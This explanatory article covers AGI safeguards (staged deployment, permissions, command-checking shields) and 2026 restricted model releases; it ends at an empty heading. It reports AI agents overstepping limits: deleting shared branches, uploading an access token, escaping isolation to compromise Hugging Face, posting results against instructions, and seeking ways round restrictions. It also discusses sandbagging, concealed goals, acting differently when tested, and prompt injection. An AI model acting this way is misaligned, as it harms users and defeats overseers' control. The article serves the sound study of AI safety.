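# Safeguards proposed for early AGI: gradual deployment, limits on a system's powers, and shields that check its commands

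## What the three safeguards are and why they are proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Nobody can yet prove in advance that such a system is safe, so researchers propose measures to limit the damage it could do. Under staged deployment, a developer gradually releases the system to more people or gives it more powers, and decides before each step whether to proceed. Permissions restrict which resources the system can reach and which kinds of action it can take. A shield is a separate program that checks each action the system proposes and can block or replace it before it runs. Developers already apply all three to the most capable models and to coding assistants.

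### AGI, agents and commands

Definitions of AGI differ. The one above is close to the one Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take the well-educated adult as their standard and score a system on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory. Expert surveys often use "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the competing definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepMind, considers a more capable system, one that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical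 tasks.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports speculation from Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, that AGI may already be here under a loose enough definition. It adds that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models. The definition matters a good deal for forecasts but less for safeguards, which have to cope with what a system can do and what it can reach, whatever people call it.

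Reach depends largely on whether the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps rather than only answering questions. A command is one action that an agent proposes, such as running a program, sending data or deleting a file. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why being an agent makes a large difference in their survey of the field, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*. If an attacker plants instructions in a document, a chatbot that reads it may produce misleading text, while an agent may run unauthorised code or send private data outside the organisation. A small error early in an agent's work can also become serious, because later steps build on it. The survey divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. It places permissions, shields and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at the acting stage, after the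 agent proposes a command and before the command takes effect.

### Four sources of harm

**Misuse** means a person deliberately directs the system to do damage, such as attacking critical infrastructure. An **honest mistake** comes from missing information. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. An **overeager action** is a harmful step that an agent takes while trying to help but that the user did not authorise, such as using a password it happened to find. **Misalignment** means a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

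This list combines two others. DeepMind's list covers misuse, mistakes, misalignment and "structural risks", which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. Checking one system's commands would do little about structural risks. The other list comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the safeguards around the company's coding agent. It distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes and misalignment, and adds prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a web page or file for instructions. Prompt injection is a form of misuse in which an outsider uses the agent to do harm.

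The borders between these categories are not sharp. Dragan and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a system that, asked to book cinema tickets, hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. By Anthropic's definitions that looks more like overeagerness, since the system is still trying to get the tickets its user wanted. DeepMind's category of misalignment is wider, because Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment whenever it comes from the model or its training, and as a mistake when it comes from surroundings the model was never told about.

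The narrower category is still useful because it covers much of what developers record. When Anthropic described its safeguards, it had not seen agents pursuing their own goals in practice, but it had logged several overeager actions internally. One agent had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, another had uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another had attempted changes to a live database. Such actions are hard to catch because they come from reasonable problem-solving that goes beyond what the user consented to, so there is no hostile reasoning to find.

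### Preparing before the evidence is clear

With most technologies, society can tolerate some accidents and learn from them. Shah and colleagues call this approach "observe and mitigate". A developer releases the technology in stages, watches for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and tightens safeguards where needed. They think this is also the right approach to most risks from AI. It does not work for what they call severe harm, an incident large enough to damage humanity significantly, because society cannot wait for the first case to learn from it. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule that out by calculation.

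Staged release is a central part of "observe and mitigate", so by DeepMind's argument it cannot be enough to protect against the worst outcomes. Other protections have to be in place before the stage where the harm becomes possible.

Precautions taken early rest on limited evidence, so they may turn out to be unworkable, disproportionate or aimed at a problem that never arises. The paper calls this the evidence dilemma. DeepMind's compromise is to prepare now for dangers that foreseeable capabilities could bring, and to defer the more speculative ones until there is more evidence. This relies heavily on an assumption of approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not jump if computing power and research effort grow gradually. If capabilities did jump, the deferred risks could arrive before anyone had prepared for them. The assumption also doesn't limit how fast capabilities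 could grow in calendar time. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and shorten the time between one level of capability and the next, leaving people little time to notice a deferred risk. In that case, they would have AI take over more of the safety work as well.

The paper sets out two lines of defence against misalignment. In the first, developers try to train a model that pursues the intended goals, using AI to help people judge work they could not assess unaided. The second is in the system around the model and is designed for the case where that training has failed. The developer restricts the model's access, keeps logs, watches for unusual behaviour and confines the work to a hardened environment, as a company's security staff would with an insider they did not trust.

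Permissions clearly belong to this outer line of defence, but the other two safeguards fit less clearly. Shah and colleagues name shields and staged deployment only as remedies for honest mistakes, along with more capable systems and a ban on using AI where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic. They expect such mistakes to cause severe harm far less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already deals with similar human mistakes. For a system that works against its operators, the paper relies on access control and monitoring, and it does not claim that a shield or a careful rollout would contain one. This is partly a difference in terminology. Dragan and colleagues want a monitor to reject an action or flag it for review when it cannot determine whether the action is safe, and a monitor that can reject a command before it runs is a shield.

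### One request, three safeguards

A case in Anthropic's log shows how the safeguards have different roles. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a repository, which stores a project's files and their full history. A branch is a parallel line of work in the repository. It can be local, on one programmer's machine, or remote, on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete every branch that matched, possibly including colleagues' work.

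Staged deployment determines who may use the system, and when. If the company had first given the agent to a few engineers working in practice repositories, an over-broad deletion would have wasted an afternoon, and the company could have delayed the wider release until it had fixed the fault. But a trial catches only the faults that show up during it, and this one might never have shown up in a practice repository with nobody else's branches in it. Misalignment makes this problem worse, because a system can behave well in a trial for the wrong reasons. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system that has learned to get its changes accepted rather than to write good code. Its developers are pleased with it and give it more permissions and less supervision, which gives it new ways to pursue the wrong goal.

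Permissions limit what the system may do. Software outside the model enforces them, so they apply however the agent interprets a request. The company might let the agent read every branch but delete only those it had created itself. An attempt to delete any other branch would then fail, whether it came from a mistake, overeagerness or a planted instruction. Shah and colleagues point out that such limits can be much tighter for an AI system than for an employee, because the system does a narrower range of tasks. A coding agent might manage with read-only access to the internet and a short list of sites where it can write, a restriction no human engineer would accept. But permissions are blunt. Some users do want old remote branches deleted, and once the company lets the agent delete them, the permission also allows deletions nobody asked for.

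The shield then decides whether this particular command should run. Anthropic's shield is a language model that reviews commands against a written policy and the user's wishes; other shields compute their answer from a mathematical safety rule. Anthropic's reviewer is meant to block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. If the user had asked to delete four named remote branches, the reviewer could properly have allowed a nearly identical command. To make such distinctions, a shield needs to know the circumstances. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer now sees the current state of the repository before it judges a command that could discard unsaved work. The company still says that the feature does not eliminate risk and advises people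 to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If a user wants to wreck a colleague's work, a shield that checks only for the user's consent will not stop them. Protection against such misuse depends on who is given access, on permissions the user cannot widen, and on policy rules that no user can waive.

### How a shield can be wrong

A shield can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous commands it lets through. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless commands it stops.

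In a hypothetical week, an agent proposes 20 dangerous commands and 10,000 harmless ones. The shield lets through 3 of the dangerous commands, a miss rate of 15%, and stops 50 of the harmless ones, a false-block rate of 0.5%. Of the 67 commands it stops, 50 are harmless, so about three in four alarms are false. This happens despite the low false-block rate simply because dangerous commands are rare.

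The operator could make the shield stricter. It might then miss only 1 dangerous command in 20 (5%) but stop 800 harmless ones (8%). Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in its own reviewer. How strict the shield should be depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false block may delay the agent for a few seconds while it finds another route, or it may frustrate users so much that they switch the shield off.

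The risk of a miss also grows with the number of dangerous commands. If each has an independent 15% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Assuming independence understates the risk when an agent keeps trying variants of a command that the shield is bad at recognising. A miss rate also applies only to the set of dangerous commands used to measure it. Anthropic found that the same reviewer missed real overeager actions about three times as often as artificial attempts to leak data.

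### A supplement to alignment

The three safeguards leave the system's aims unchanged. Alignment, in the sense of training a system to have good aims, tries to keep the system from considering harmful commands, or from favoring them if it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which discusses systems far beyond human ability. He called restrictions on what an AI can do "capability control" and attempts to shape its aims "motivation selection".

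Bostrom regarded capability control as temporary. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading-group guide to his book, summarises the difficulties. An isolated system has to interact with the world somehow to be useful. A system deliberately kept weak may be too weak to be worth running, or still strong enough to be dangerous, and a strong one can infer a lot from very little information. The guide also warns that while one developer restrains its system, a less careful one can overtake it with an unrestrained system. Limits of this kind provide time, but *Superintelligence 20*, a later part of the guide, reports Bostrom's view that people will at some point want to choose what the AI is motivated to do.

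DeepMind reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to help align their successors, and they argue that only the first line of defence makes this possible. An aligned model would do its best at the task. Good safeguards might prevent a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but it could still do the research badly or sabotage it in ways that are hard to detect.

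Some people expect more from external limits. *Superintelligence 13* says a restrained system might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it is more important for AI systems to live under shared institutions that keep the peace than to have the right values, much as people trust neighbours whose values they do not know. The case for limiting early AGI is more modest than Hanson's. Shah and colleagues expect their training methods to leave some gaps, and while those gaps remain, a developer needs something outside the model that can stop a bad command.

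## Introducing a system in stages

A developer learns a lot about a system by using it, but every use carries some risk. Staged deployment therefore starts with few users and limited powers. A gate consists of the decision point between two stages and the evidence a system needs to pass it.

A full sequence has four stages. The first is restricted research use, in which the people building the system train and test it in an isolated environment. The second is internal use, in which the developer's employees use it for their ordinary tasks. The developer then offers it to vetted outside users, and finally to everyone.

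### What one developer requires at each stage

OpenAI described its own version in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. It has three stages because OpenAI counts access for vetted outside users as part of external release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A longer account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the mix of safeguards changes from stage to stage.

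| Stage | Setting | Evidence OpenAI gathers | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environment without live internet access | Repeated attempts by OpenAI's own models to get through the barriers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, including replays of past coding sessions | Alignment, misuse classifiers and monitoring |
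| External release | Many more users, tasks and environments | Further safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models | Alignment, misuse classifiers and later investigation |

Containment is strictest when a model has the fewest users, and 日本時事新聞 gives three reasons for this from OpenAI. Research models have not finished the safety training and review that a public model goes through. Researchers sometimes run them on a scale no customer would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody inspects individually. OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.

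OpenAI considers the move to internal use a large change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Safeguards that depend more on the model behaving well replace isolation at this stage.

Some capabilities may never be released beyond selected outside users. OpenAI offers its strongest tools for cyber defence and the life sciences only to experts it has vetted. These experts can report faults that the company's employees would not recognise, and the vetting makes it harder for attackers to get access. General release would remove that barrier, however well the trial went.

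Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a system needs. The group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation or call for stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The final decision therefore lies with executives who also answer for the company's commercial results.

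The framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well, because adding them just before release would be too late.

### Wider powers as well as a wider audience

A system can become more dangerous even if its number of users stays the same. Suppose 200 engineers use a coding agent that can only read files. If their company later lets it edit the files, then run programs, then change live systems, each step allows mistakes that were impossible before.

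Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, builds this into a plan for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes control of AGI development. She does not take a position on whether the government should do so. Her plan has four checkpoints for each model:

1. Before pre-training, the long first phase of training.
2. After pre-training, before the further training that adapts the model and adds safety features.
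3. Before internal deployment, which the project could approve for some purposes and refuse for others.
4. At "permission expansion points", before the model gets additional access to systems, data or computing resources.

At each checkpoint the technical team must present a safety case to a board of technical experts. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular environment. For example, the developers of the agent from the previous section, which might delete a colleague's branches, could claim that letting it delete remote branches will not cause permanent loss of work. They could support this by claiming that the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days and that the agent cannot touch those copies. Records of successful restorations would be evidence for the first claim, and attempts to reach the copies from the agent's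 account would test the second. Reviewers can then challenge each claim separately. If the company later gives the agent administrator rights on the server, the second claim may no longer hold, and the safety case would fail without it. The case should therefore be reviewed again whenever the agent gets a new permission.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants each case to include an emergency plan for risks that emerge after deployment. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step, and the board would set the level of risk it will accept. She cites the US nuclear regulator, which requires designers to show that a reactor would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Existing AI frameworks have no comparable figure.

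The team bears the burden of proof for moving to the next stage. If it cannot justify the move, the project stays at its current stage, even if nobody has found a problem. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of leaning the other way, saying that one of its posts favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Because test results are often inconclusive, two developers could run identical tests and still disagree about a release solely because they place the burden of proof differently.

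A strict standard may also be impossible to meet. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be unable to produce a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. OpenAI has moved some way towards her position. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It still regards full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse with the rigour used in aviation or nuclear power.

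### Going back a stage

A developer also needs a way to undo a decision that turns out badly. OpenAI has built a central "Control Room" that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too.

Someone still has to notice the problem and give the instruction. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster switch would have saved very little of that time.

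Pausing by default when in doubt can shorten the decision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, OpenAI set a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. After the September incident, the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

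Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt training. One designated person, who has no contact with the model in case it has learned to manipulate people, would carry out the request. Longer halts would need increasingly senior approval, with a written justification within the hour, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. She accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks requiring senior approval limits the damage.

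After releasing a system to outside users, the developer can cut off access to a model it hosts or go back to an older version. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies. Withdrawing a model quickly also doesn't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that posted a research result on a public site after being told to share it only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the idea and used it in a series of record-setting entries to a public benchmark. Nobody was hurt, but a leaked password or a customer's private data would have been just as hard to take back.

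### The case for staging

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an early statement of the argument, says that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes are relatively low. It adds that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so developers should expect to learn more from deployment than from planning in isolation. The post is mainly about releasing a series of increasingly powerful models, and staged deployment applies the same reasoning to a single model.

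Releasing a single model in stages can let its developer find a fault after fewer failures. Suppose a fault causes harm once in 10,000 uses. If 100 employees each use the system 20 times a day, they will meet the fault about once every five days, so the developer can find it after one or two failures. If the system went straight to the public, at 10 million uses a day, people would meet the fault about 1,000 times on the first day.

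OpenAI's experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods is a good example of gradual deployment working, because failures came to light while only a few people were using the model. After running its usual tests, the company gave some employees access. According to OpenAI, this limited use exposed failures the tests had missed, and the company paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account. The replay was a modest test,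 since the set was small and the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way twice.

Keeping the number of users small limits exposure only while the system cannot reach people outside that group. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of the risk. The system that harmed Hugging Face was still at the first stage, and no outsider was using it.

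Most experts in a 2023 survey supported deploying AI systems in stages. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 51 replied. Staged deployment scored 1.33 on average, with 92.2% agreeing. Gradual scaling, the proposal that developers increase the size of training runs gradually, scored 1.16, with 80.4% agreeing.

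Those scores look less impressive beside the average of 1.39 across all 50 practices and the 1.90 for assessing risk before deployment. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements about deployment were too general, since the right strategy depends on the circumstances. The researchers chose the sample themselves, about half the respondents worked at companies trying to build AGI, and none had to say how staging should work in practice. The survey is good evidence that staging was uncontroversial among these specialists in 2023, but it doesn't show much about how well staging works.

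### What a clean trial proves

A trial without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, a trial of *n* uses would have had a less than 5% chance of finishing without a failure.

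Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 clean uses, the bound is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 uses. At 10 million uses a day, that would still allow 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial is too small to establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean uses, which is three days of use at the public scale and more than any trial among employees will produce.

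Stages still help, because each stage without a failure increases *n*. If a new stage has ten times as many uses as the failure-free record so far, the bound allows an average of 30 failures in that stage (10*n* × 3/*n*), whatever the value of *n*. A developer who monitors the system can stop after the first failure. Thirty spoiled spreadsheets may be acceptable if they reveal a fault, but a bound that allows 30 failures is useless when even one would be a disaster.

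Fixing a fault also creates a slightly different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Schuett and colleagues asked whether developers should treat significant updates much like new models, including by repeating the risk assessment. Of the respondents, 80.4% agreed and 13.7% disagreed, one of the survey's higher rates of disagreement.

The 3/*n* bound is also optimistic because it assumes that the uses are independent. The 10,000 uses might come from 50 engineers who each repeat much the same task 200 times. In the extreme case where all of an engineer's uses succeed or fail together, the trial contains only 50 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 6%, or 600,000 failures a day at the public scale. Failures can also cluster after release, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. After months without trouble, a new phrase on a popular website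 could trigger the same fault in many sessions at once.

Conditions also change between the trial and the release. OpenAI says that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. For example, it had designed its tests for models that worked over shorter periods than its long-running model. A trial with read-only access cannot show how often an agent would delete the wrong file. Public release also exposes the system to attackers. They search for weaknesses that employees would find only by chance, then use them repeatedly, so a failure rate measured among employees does not apply after release.

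The bound fails for a system that behaves differently when tested. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell testing from deployment, and warns that they may deliberately underperform in tests or conceal their goals. A dangerous system that behaves well whenever it recognises a trial is as likely as a safe system to produce a clean record. The record is then no evidence of safety, and extending the trial from 10,000 uses to a million would not help. Real work may give the system fewer signs that it is being watched, so limited internal use has some advantage over an artificial test. But a system could also notice that its powers are still narrow and wait for the next gate.

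### If the first dangerous failure is abrupt

Gradual deployment assumes that a developer gets to learn from its failures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, doubted this in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023), his response to a draft of OpenAI's post. The draft said that deploying less powerful systems first would "avoid" a situation in which humanity has one shot to get it right. Soares replied that he did not think it would help with the one-shot problems or smooth out the sharp changes he expected. The published post says "minimize" instead of "avoid".

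Soares says he is recording a disagreement about sharp changes, not arguing for it there. Elsewhere in the comments, he says early AGI systems may be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and gives this as one reason there might be no second chance.

Staging offers no good protection against a failure that is both abrupt and irreversible, but the objection holds only in that case. If a failure is abrupt but reversible, the developer can withdraw the system and repair the damage. If it is irreversible but follows a series of smaller failures, the developer has a chance to stop in time.

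OpenAI replies that such a failure is less likely than it once thought. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it used to see AGI as a sudden moment and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) objects that OpenAI does not make clear what it means by "continuous" progress, and that its plan relies on unproved assumptions. The reply is also weakened by OpenAI's earlier post, in which the company expected the transition to happen quickly in its final stages even if it started slowly. That would leave the least time between gates when the systems were most dangerous.

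Even if capabilities grow smoothly, their consequences may not, because a model only slightly better than its predecessor at getting past a barrier may be the first to succeed. Something like this happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it, so their good record was a poor guide to its behaviour.

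The events of 2026 nevertheless give the defenders some support. The failures at OpenAI were serious, but people noticed them and the company changed its plans. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In a report later that month, the company called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". So at least some dangerous behaviour appeared before it was catastrophic, and a developer was willing to slow down because of it. Developers might not get that kind of warning from a system that hid its behaviour during trials.

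When the possible harm is irreversible, a gate therefore needs evidence that can be gathered before any failure occurs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a thorough understanding of the model's internal workings or a mathematical proof of safety, but she doubts that full safety cases are possible yet for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

Developers could also keep the steps between models small, so that experience with one is more relevant to the next. In the 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones. This was among the least popular ideas, with a score of 0.64, and 16.2% of respondents disagreed with it, more than with any other practice on the list. Respondents did not have to give reasons, but one possible objection is that a company following this rule would sometimes have to hold back its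 best model.

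## Staged releases of frontier models

In 2019 OpenAI released its best model, GPT-2, in stages. The language model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. During those nine months, outside researchers found that readers considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and the company found no strong evidence of misuse. But two computer science graduates had published their own copy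 of the full-size model in August, so withholding the original for another three months protected very little.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The restrictions of 2026 began with software security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that only the most skilled people could still match at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. In a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of serious flaws. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker remotely crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

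Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers got hold of a comparable model. Anthropic would not release the model generally until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these first on a less dangerous model. It did not say what share of those outputs the safeguards could miss, so outsiders could not tell how close the model was to meeting the condition for general release.

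The partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. By 22 May, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

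On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released a public version within ten days of that post. It describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for everyone and has extra safeguards, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5, which went to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

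Fable 5's safeguards flag certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers. Most requests go to the full model, but flagged ones go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that cannot reason well enough to complete the most dangerous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The user still gets an answer, but a weaker one. A vetted security team using Mythos 5 can ask the full model questions about software flaws that Fable 5 would flag.

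Releasing separate public and restricted versions lets a developer decide separately who may use a model and who may use its most dangerous abilities. A novelist or an accountant loses almost nothing by using the public version. The older model takes over in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic's current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. On a test of scientific research tasks, the restricted version scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

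Biologists and security analysts would meet the safeguards much more often than the average of once in 20 sessions. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would go to the older model. This helps explain how Anthropic could release Fable 5 so soon after its post of 2 June, in which it described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge. The company appears to have settled for strong safeguards with a high false-block rate in a few fields.

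The arrangement also relies more on the safeguards. With Mythos Preview, an attacker first had to get access to the model. With Fable 5, anyone can reach a model that has the dangerous abilities, and the safeguards have to stop people from using those abilities. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a broad way around the safeguards. It aimed to make any workarounds narrow or expensive, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect successful attacks and shut them down.

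### The US government restricts two developers

On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

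The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models over a single narrow finding would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

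Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. But the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little information with which to judge the government's case.

OpenAI faced a restriction of its own two weeks later. On 26 June it said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged the model better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not think the model crossed the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI conceded that other tools might make the model more dangerous in ways it had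 not foreseen, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it did not want officials choosing the users to become "the long-term default". It called the restriction temporary and expected broader availability within weeks.

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials were still working out the process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, without any law or oversight. She and OpenAI both objected to the procedure, and their objections would stand even if the danger were real. A developer that picks its users can at least publish its criteria and let people apply. OpenAI did not name the approved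 customers, so a rejected company could not compare its case with theirs.

Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but Anthropic knew who all of its users were. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic had judged the original finding minor from the start, so any safety gain from those 18 days would have to come from the commitments.

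### Google's restriction and wider access to Mythos

In September Anthropic again paired a public model with a restricted one, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. On 30 September Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now because of safety concerns. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company released it only to a restricted group. In less than six months, three leading American developers had each limited access to a new flagship model.

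A week later, Anthropic made Project Glasswing's emergency arrangement more permanent. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work, and existing Glasswing partners move into these levels. The programme covers Mythos models and also gives approved teams versions of Anthropic's ordinary models with fewer blocks on security work.

### Anthropic's three delays in November

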